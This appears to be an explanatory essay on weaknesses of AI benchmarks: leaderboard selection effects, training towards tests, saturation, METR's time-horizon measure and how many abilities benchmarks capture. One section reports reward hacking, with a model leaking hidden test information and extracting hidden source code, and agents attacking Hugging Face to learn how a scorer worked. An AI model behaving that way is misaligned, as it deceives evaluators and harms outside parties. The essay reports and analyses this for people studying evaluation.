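Equal practice therefore corrects for training on the test task much better than for memorised answers. If one model has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark, it keeps that advantage even when every model gets the same practice questions. Fresh tasks are the better test in that case.

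Equal practice is also hard to apply to the models people argue about most. Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models. Many benchmarks no longer come with practice material. Customers who plan to use a model as sold may also care more about how well it does without extra training, and Zhang and colleagues still recommend ordinary testing for that purpose.

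Some decisions depend on whether a model can do a specific task, which even a perfect ranking of models can't show. For example, a company's safety policy might take effect when a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. If contamination has raised every score by an unknown amount, the company may know which of its models is best at hacking without knowing whether any of them can carry out that kind of attack.

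## What happens when a score becomes a target

Contamination can happen by accident, but companies also have reasons to raise their scores on purpose, because high scores attract customers and investors. They can do this without seeing any of the answers in advance.

Economists know the problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A bug-fixing score is informative as long as getting better at fixing bugs is the easiest way to raise it. If it is easier to publish only the best of many results, or to exploit quirks of the scoring program, the score can rise while the ability stays the same.

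### Publishing only the best result

Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a popular leaderboard that ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard estimates a strength π for each model, so that model i beats model j with probability

π_i/(π_i + π_j).

It then converts the strengths to a points scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

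Visitors write new prompts every day, so there is no answer key to memorise. But companies could test unreleased models under code names, look at the scores and publish only one score. Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that in early 2025 Meta tested 27 private versions, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified the developers by asking the anonymous models who made them.

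The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the company with 27 versions then made one model public, which ranked second. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators, who said Meta had customised this entry to appeal to people and should have made that clearer. They added a separate entry for the version Meta had released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

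Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score raises the published score even if the versions are all equally good, just as picking the best of several runs does. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, but luck in the votes means each test gives either 1,190 or 1,210, with equal probability. A company that tests one copy gets 1,200 on average. If it tests two copies and publishes the better score, it gets 1,210 unless both copies score 1,190, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is 1,205. With five copies, the average is about 1,209.

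Real scores can take many more values. With evenly matched opponents and no ties, the standard error of a score is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. The table shows how far the best score would then exceed the true one, on average.

| Equally good versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
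| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues estimated a larger advantage by simulation, about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary elsewhere in their paper gives about 100 points from ten. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends on the spread of the simulated scores, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

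That is close to the 14 points in the table, so 14 points seems about right for luck alone. A 50-point gain from 20 versions would require scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the versions would probably have to differ in how much voters really like them. LMArena says that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. But a version that wins more votes isn't necessarily better at anything else.

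Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. Most of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the difference was within the margin of error, which is true because the 95% intervals extended about 20 points each way. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose the higher score benefits from this kind of error.

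LMArena's better answer is that the luck fades as people cast new votes after the release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the leaderboard's policy as of April 2026, treats a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough of these votes have come in. Companies may still test several versions in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a cap, such as three versions at a time, and for every score to stay public. Willison also objects to the hidden scores, because they obscure how well companies are building useful models and encourage them to game the leaderboard. New votes can correct the published score, but readers still can't tell whether the company tested one version or 27.

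### Training towards the test

A benchmark with automatic scoring can also serve as a training environment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. A coding benchmark already has the tasks and the scoring program. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to fix a bug and four of them pass the tests, so the average score is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training adjusts the model in proportion to how far each attempt is from that average, which is 0.75 above for a pass and 0.25 below for a failure.

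A developer who doesn't want to train on the benchmark can train on thousands of similar tasks instead. This teaches useful skills, but it also rewards anything else that passes the tests. For example, suppose a task asks for a function that finds the second-largest number in a list. If no test uses a list where the largest number appears twice, training reinforces a function that fails on such lists as strongly as a correct one.

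Training on a test's past prompts can raise a model's score even when the test keeps changing. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received from Chatbot Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. They trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7%, and the 70% copy won 49.9%. On MMLU they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data hadn't made them better in general.

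LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a company could gain as much on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues point out that the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%. That is reassuring for ordinary models, but it might be much weaker for a model trained to do well on ArenaHard, as Goodhart's law would predict.

It is hard to tell from high scores alone whether companies are training on a benchmark. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. But scores could also be that high because the benchmark has become too easy.

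A better check is whether models do suspiciously well on one famous task compared with similar ones. Willison asks each major new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, an image format that lets a language model draw by writing code. The test began as a joke but became so well known that people suspected companies of training for it.

*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, such as a heron on a skateboard. Seven models from different companies drew each one three times, which gave 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, vehicle and action in each drawing from 1 to 5.

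Pelicans came sixth among the eight animals, bicycles came fifth among the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle came 42nd among the 48 combinations. This doesn't settle the question, because pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw. So Castillo used all seven models to estimate the difficulty of each combination and looked for models that scored higher than expected. If a model's drawings are usually 0.3 points better than average, its pelicans on bicycles should be about 0.3 points better too. If they were 0.9 points better, the extra 0.6 would need another explanation.

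He made three such estimates for each model, one each for pelicans, bicycles and the famous combination. Only one of the 21 was significant at the 5% level. Gemini 3.5 Flash drew bicycles 0.27 points better than expected (p = 0.022). Chance alone would produce about one such result in 21, and this one isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value of about 0.002. The largest estimate for the famous combination, 0.35 points for GLM-5.2, wasn't significant (p = 0.12).

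All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but so did 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters and 19 of the 21 herons on bicycles. The direction may therefore not be a sign of memorisation. Willison (2026) called the study excellent and much more diligent than his own spot checks with other animals and vehicles.

The study is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The confidence intervals extended about 0.6 points each way on average, and Castillo did little to check how reliable the AI judge was. He also compared each model with the average of all seven, so if every company had trained equally hard for the pelican, the combination would only have looked easier than it is. However, its 42nd place makes a large shared effect unlikely.

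The study also can't detect training on SVG drawing in general, because that would improve all 48 combinations. Castillo says that Google DeepMind does this openly and that other companies may do it quietly. This seems much less objectionable than practising one picture, since customers may want a model that draws well.

### Models that exploit the scoring

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend, without doing the task. A model can do this during the test even if nobody at the company that developed it wants it to.

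In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

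METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None published |

A model's score can depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester leaves out the attempts that involved cheating.

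None of these ways of scoring cheating is clearly correct. Counting it as failure, which is METR's usual method, may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out could leave only the easier tasks, if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. METR also lost the data for several informative long tasks this way, and it had few to begin with. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more.

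Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of its figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, Sol's developer. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

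Testers may be able to reduce cheating, since METR believes that how often models cheat depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. But they can only correct a score for the cheating they detect. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's misbehaviour, much of which was easy to see. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

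Models can also cause harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents' most common reason for the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it.

### Whether publishing benchmarks speeds up progress

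If companies train towards public tests, publishing a benchmark might speed up development of the ability it measures. This worries people who think AI is already developing too fast. In the online discussion *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* ("EV" is expected value), Michael Dickens calls faster development the biggest drawback of benchmarking by far. One of his reasons is that benchmarks make progress more visible, which encourages investment.

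Another participant adds that benchmarks give companies clear targets to race towards and better tools for measuring their own progress. The same participant doubts that benchmarks will alert people to the danger, which is the main benefit safety researchers hope for, and expects that only an obvious jump in ability or an incident affecting the general public will do so.

A commenter in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain* suggests a possible defence of public benchmarks. The leading companies already have plenty of internal benchmarks but don't publish the results, so a public one would help them little, while everyone else would learn how far AI had progressed and could make better decisions. The commenter also recalls an argument that a benchmark is of limited use for training if its tasks cover only a small part of a field.

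The main disagreement is about what companies would do without the public benchmark. If they already have good private tests, a public one probably won't help them much with measurement. But private tests don't produce a public ranking, so this defence doesn't answer the concerns about the race or the investment. Wei describes evals as incentives for researchers, which also suggests that public benchmarks direct effort towards particular abilities.

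A benchmark can direct effort without speeding up AI overall, because engineers who spend a month on a genomics benchmark would otherwise have spent it on something else. A useful study would compare progress on abilities that have a prominent public benchmark with progress on similar abilities that don't, before and after the benchmark's publication. The effect probably also depends on the ability. A company has strong commercial reasons to advertise a model that can automate AI research, but hardly any to advertise one that can help someone make a pathogen.

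*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends sharing sensitive tests privately with other developers, the government and outside evaluators, and perhaps publishing a small, partly random selection. It warns that the tests may contain dangerous information and that their solutions may end up in training data.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models under human direction, calls for evaluators outside the leading companies to keep writing new tests and hold some of them back. But if the evaluators published the scores, companies could still compete over them, and the scores could still attract the investment that Dickens worries about.

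## Replacing benchmarks that models have outgrown

Evaluators have to keep writing new tests because models outgrow the old ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that testers can no longer tell them apart. Suppose five models score between 98% and 99% on a maths test with 500 questions. They are at most five questions apart, so luck or a few errors in the answer key could easily decide their order. A sixth model that was far better at maths could beat the leader by only one percentage point.

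### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 widely used text benchmarks and distinguish saturation from stagnation. Stagnation means only that the top models' scores are too close to separate, whether those scores are high or low. If the five models all scored about 40% on the maths test, they might share a weakness that a new training method will remove. Harder questions would be of little use, because the models can't yet answer most of the existing ones.

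The researchers rated each benchmark with an index based on the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

SE is the standard error of the gap. S is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on one choice. The ordinary standard error uses the number of tasks, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root. Suppose the best model scores 93% and the fifth scores 90% on 2,500 tasks. Their formula treats the 2,500 tasks as if there were only 50:

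SE = √((0.93 × 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.10)/50), or 5.6 points.

R is then 0.54 and S is about 0.75, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 2,500 tasks, the standard error is 0.8 points, R is 3.8 and S is less than one millionth. By the ordinary formula, the first model is clearly better than the fifth.

The same thing happens with real benchmarks. The table gives five of the researchers' examples, with the last two columns recalculated from the full number of tasks. Gaps above 1.96 in the last column are statistically significant.

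| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth | S with √n | S with n | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Under 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Under 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Under 0.001 | 8.7 |

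Both versions of the index put these benchmarks in the same order, but they rate LiveCodeBench's saturation very differently. Across all 60 benchmarks, the two versions gave similar rankings (a correlation of 0.92), but they assigned the same saturation level, out of five, to only 18.3% of the benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n because benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. Related questions are another reason to reduce n, but they would justify reducing 2,500 to 50 only if the questions came in groups of 50 near-copies. The index is therefore useful for comparing how tightly the top models cluster on different benchmarks, but much less useful for counting the benchmarks on which nobody can tell them apart. Using the full n could only lower the count of 29.

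The index also ignores a benchmark's actual ceiling and uses the best score so far instead. A benchmark on which the top five models all scored zero would therefore have an index of 1. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its top models score only about 79%, so by the researchers' definition it has stagnated.

### What makes a benchmark last

Akhtar and colleagues analysed many properties of benchmarks together and found that age and number of tasks predicted saturation most consistently. When they looked at age alone, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a weak trend that wasn't statistically significant.

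Part of the effect of size comes from the formula. With scores of 93% and 90%, S is 0.88 for 500 tasks and 0.16 for 100,000, although the models are just as close. More tasks help testers separate models only if some models solve them and others don't. If the top five models all solve the same 450 of 500 tasks, the other 50 determine the ranking, and adding a thousand tasks that all five solve would not change it.

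The finding that private test sets saturate about as fast as public ones is weaker still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true share would run from 15% to 85%. Expert-written benchmarks seemed less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but even very hard expert questions haven't stayed difficult for long recently.

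| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later best score | Time between | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% (March 2021) | 99.2% (2025) | About 4 years | The later score is on Math-500, a selection of 500 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | 14 months | Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) | About 6 months | The harness; the later score is 62.7% with the Standard one |

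The MATH scores come from Akhtar and colleagues. The launch score for FrontierMath comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the launch score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize's paper on that benchmark. The later scores on both are OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra.

Three benchmarks are too few to show that lifetimes are getting shorter, and SuperGLUE, from 2019, lasted only about 18 months before models passed the human score, according to Esposito and Zhang. But designers clearly can't count on several years of use just because the best models initially score near zero.

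OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" both of the newer benchmarks, by which it means that one model scores near the top. This doesn't quite meet Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, which requires several models to score too close together to separate. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, so the benchmark could still separate them. FrontierMath Tier 4 can still rank models worse than Astra, but with 43 problems it has almost no room to show that a later model is better.

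### A scale with no ceiling

Replacing a benchmark also interrupts the record of progress, since nobody can directly compare 95% on the old test with 20% on the new one. METR's time horizon is meant to avoid this by measuring models by how long their tasks take people, a scale with no upper limit. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR could combine tasks lasting a few seconds with tasks lasting a working day. This let METR put GPT-2, which barely managed a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as a model released six years later that could write complex programs.

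*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method and reanalyses METR's data. METR used 228 software tasks, each with a program that scores the result. Typically, about four software engineers attempt each task while METR times them. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so two and eight hours give four hours. Each model then attempts the task several times on its own, and how long it takes doesn't matter.

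METR fits a curve to each model's results, on the assumption that its chance of success, p, falls steadily with each doubling of the human time, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here α reflects how capable the model is, and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. At that point the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. With t in minutes, α = 5.6 and β = 0.7, the horizon is 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours. The same curve predicts 81% success on one-hour tasks and 21% on 16-hour tasks.

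Someone who needs reliable work may care more about the horizon at a higher success rate. In this example, the 80% horizon is only about 65 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 99% horizons would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

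### Problems with the human times

The scale's accuracy depends on the human times, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons under different assumptions. METR's averages leave out failed attempts. If two engineers finish a task in two hours and two others give up after five, the recorded time is two hours, which makes the task look easier than it was. Taking failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically too long or too short by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

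The growth rate was much more stable. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. But the analysis couldn't show whether METR had used better engineers for the harder tasks, which could change the slope.

Nguyen and Fithian found that equal proportional increases in the time tasks take people don't make them equally harder for models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and estimated each task's difficulty from how models did on it. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their results make it harder to say how much ability each doubling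 of the horizon represents, though they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and removed or revised some of the old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. When tasks change, horizons can therefore remain more comparable than percentage scores, but the old and new values aren't exactly comparable.

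### Why METR ran out of long tasks

A scale with no ceiling still needs tasks near the level of the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. Even the expanded suite had only 31 tasks of at least eight hours, including five of at least 16 hours.

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, testers need tasks it usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves. Suppose a model solves 80% of four-hour tasks and 65% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points puts its horizon at about 49 hours. If the model had solved 70% of the 16-hour tasks instead, its horizon would be about 141 hours. Five tasks are too few to distinguish 65% from 70%, since a model that solved three of them would have a 95% Wilson interval from 23% to 88%.

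This is roughly what happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but the interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up. In June, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR scored cheating.

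A range with few tasks is also easier to train for. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon. Most of these tasks involved hacking contests or machine learning, which companies were already training models on.

In November 2026, METR released a new version in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon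 now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, and METR would soon need tasks that take people months.

### Four kinds of replacement

The simplest replacement for a saturated benchmark is a set of harder questions. Scoring stays easy because a program can still compare a short answer with a key. But each new set has to be harder than the last, fewer people can write the questions, and FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only 14 months.

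Longer tasks are closer to real work, and they test whether a model can keep to a plan and recover from mistakes. A program can still check the results of many of them, but METR's November update includes tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. A test like this leaves plenty of room for scores to rise, but it can't rank models while they all fail. It also takes up the time of experts who would otherwise be writing benchmarks.

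Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, keep their format but regularly replace their tasks. LiveBench still has the highest saturation index in the earlier table. New tasks protect against memorised answers, but if they are no harder than the old ones, a model that could solve last month's tasks will probably solve this month's too.

The last option is to use problems that nobody has solved. FrontierMath Erdős, from Epoch AI, contains 68 such problems written in Lean. They are named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left many open questions. As with First Proof's unpublished problems, no model can have learned the answers in training, but each problem works only once.

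However, nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it. Some may need only an overlooked trick, while others may be beyond every mathematician and model for decades. If one model solves three of the 68 problems and another solves five, the difference could easily be due to chance. But a solution is valuable in itself, which is true of hardly any other benchmark task.

### What new benchmarks cost

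The prize money alone for Humanity's Last Exam was $500,000 for 2,500 final questions, or $200 per question. That excludes the cost of the organisers' staff and the later corrections.

For long tasks, the main expense is likely to be timing how long people take. Timing four successful attempts at each of 50 tasks that take a working week would require 8,000 hours of skilled work, or about four years for one person. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that would cost $800,000, not counting failed attempts or the time needed to write the tasks. This may be why METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, which is much cheaper but makes the least certain part of the scale depend on guesswork.

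Running a test can be expensive too. Four runs of ARC-AGI-3 at the settings that gave Astra its best Standard score would cost about $104,000, which helps explain why testers often publish the result of a single run without an error bar.

Esposito and Zhang argue that these costs will rise at an increasing rate. To stay useful, questions must get harder as the best models improve, and each increase in difficulty costs more than the last because fewer experts can write the questions. They also expect companies to spend too little on good benchmarks. Suppose checking a benchmark's answers would cost $200,000 and be worth $1 million in total to the people who use the scores. If the benchmark's owner receives only a tenth of that value, or $100,000, it has no financial reason to do the work.

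The argument about underinvestment is convincing, since most people who use a benchmark's scores pay nothing for them. But Esposito and Zhang assume rather than derive that costs accelerate in this way. They support the assumption with evidence of scarce expertise from micro1, a company whose platform covers over a thousand professionals. Other approaches may be cheaper. Mathematicians had already posed Erdős's problems, so Epoch AI didn't have to pay anyone to invent them, and models can now help find faulty questions.

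### When saturation means mastery

If a saturated benchmark measures a clearly defined ability well, the top models may all score near the ceiling because they have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation is a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery.

To tell the difference, testers can use fresh tasks, as Scale AI did with GSM1k. They can also look at the remaining failures. If most of these come from wrong answer keys, the models have probably reached the real ceiling. A score above that ceiling is a warning sign, as it was on SWE-bench Pro.

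A model that masters a benchmark's tasks may still fall well short of the ability people associate with the benchmark's name. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize doesn't consider saturating ARC-AGI-3 proof of artificial general intelligence, because the benchmark's closed, predictable puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world.

Some uses also require more reliability than a perfect score can demonstrate. A model that solves all 43 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier could still have a true failure rate of nearly 7% on similar problems, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a model completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit falls to about 0.3%. That rate would be excellent for homework help, but a hospital that used the model to check a million prescriptions a year could still face up to 3,000 mistakes.

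## How many different abilities a large set of benchmarks measures

Because good benchmarks are expensive, it matters what each new one adds. Suppose four models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on a maths benchmark, and 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% on a coding benchmark. The correlation between the two is 1, so each model's maths score predicts its coding score exactly. The coding benchmark still shows how much coding each model can do, but it reveals no differences between the models beyond those the maths benchmark already showed.

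### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. In statistics, this idea is represented by the general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The share is usually higher for language models.

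A high average correlation means that a large set of benchmarks carries surprisingly little independent information. The formula is the one for grouped tasks: k benchmarks with a mean correlation of r are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

uncorrelated ones. Twelve benchmarks with a mean correlation of 0.79 are therefore worth 12/9.69, or about 1.24. When someone averages unrelated scores, a model's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out, so the average varies less between models than the separate scores do. With these twelve benchmarks, very little cancels out, and the average varies as much as if it combined only 1.24 unrelated scores.

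The same numbers can be used to predict how much of the variance one dimension explains. The first principal component is the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, after all the benchmarks are put on a common scale. It should explain about 9.69/12, or 81%, of the variance.

The figure of 1.24 depends on the formula used, so it isn't a literal count of abilities. Krakauer uses another standard formula for the number of dimensions, which gives about 1.5 for the same twelve benchmarks. The remaining 19% is also large enough to matter in some comparisons. If scores on one benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, predicting a model's score from its position on the main dimension alone will typically be off by 6 or 7 points. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one, but it could easily hide which of two current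 leaders is better at a particular job.

### What a current leaderboard shows

The correlation of 0.79 comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs every model on the leaderboard in the same harness. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main tests use the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

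Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks with many steps and tools. They include GDPval and a test in which an agent handles a bank's customer requests. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Buyers might reasonably hope to learn something from the economic scores that they can't learn from the academic ones.

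The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, close to the 81% that the formula predicts. To test whether a second component should count, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the results with tables of random numbers of the same size. A component counts if it explains more variance than the corresponding component in 95% of the random tables. The first component explained 9.53 times the variance of a single benchmark, above the threshold of 1.79. The second explained 0.91 times, below its threshold of 1.57. Only the first component therefore counted, so there was no separate component for the economic benchmarks.

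When Zhu extracted three factors anyway and removed the trend over time, the economic benchmarks did group together. But the same group included two non-economic benchmarks, a hard coding test and a general knowledge test, so it is doubtful that the factor represents paid work in particular.

Zhu's other test estimated a model's score on one hidden economic benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 points, using the three factors instead of the average would reduce the typical error from 4.7 points to 4.3. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excluded zero.

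These results are compatible. The rule for counting factors excludes any dimension too weak to distinguish clearly from noise with 96 results, but such a dimension can still improve a prediction slightly.

The gain appeared only with linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Using three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks at least as much as predictions of the economic ones. Zhu's study is therefore evidence that one number doesn't fully describe these models, but it doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. This is partly because the other three economic benchmarks were always among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would have been a better test, but Zhu didn't do this.

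### Why studies find one factor, three or eight

Other researchers have reached different counts, from one to eight. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found eight, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgement. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Ryan Kearns kept five factors in the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

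| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors | Rule for the number of factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Comparison with random data |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Strength above 1, and 85% of the variance in total |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Comparison with random data |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | Comparison with random data |
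| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Comparison with random data |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rules for counting factors. Maimon and colleagues counted every factor that explains more variance than a single task has. This rule is lenient for a small sample. In a table of random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks, more than a dozen factors would meet it. Their real scores are far from random, so the eight factors needn't be noise, but a stricter rule might well have kept fewer. They say that eight isn't the only correct number.

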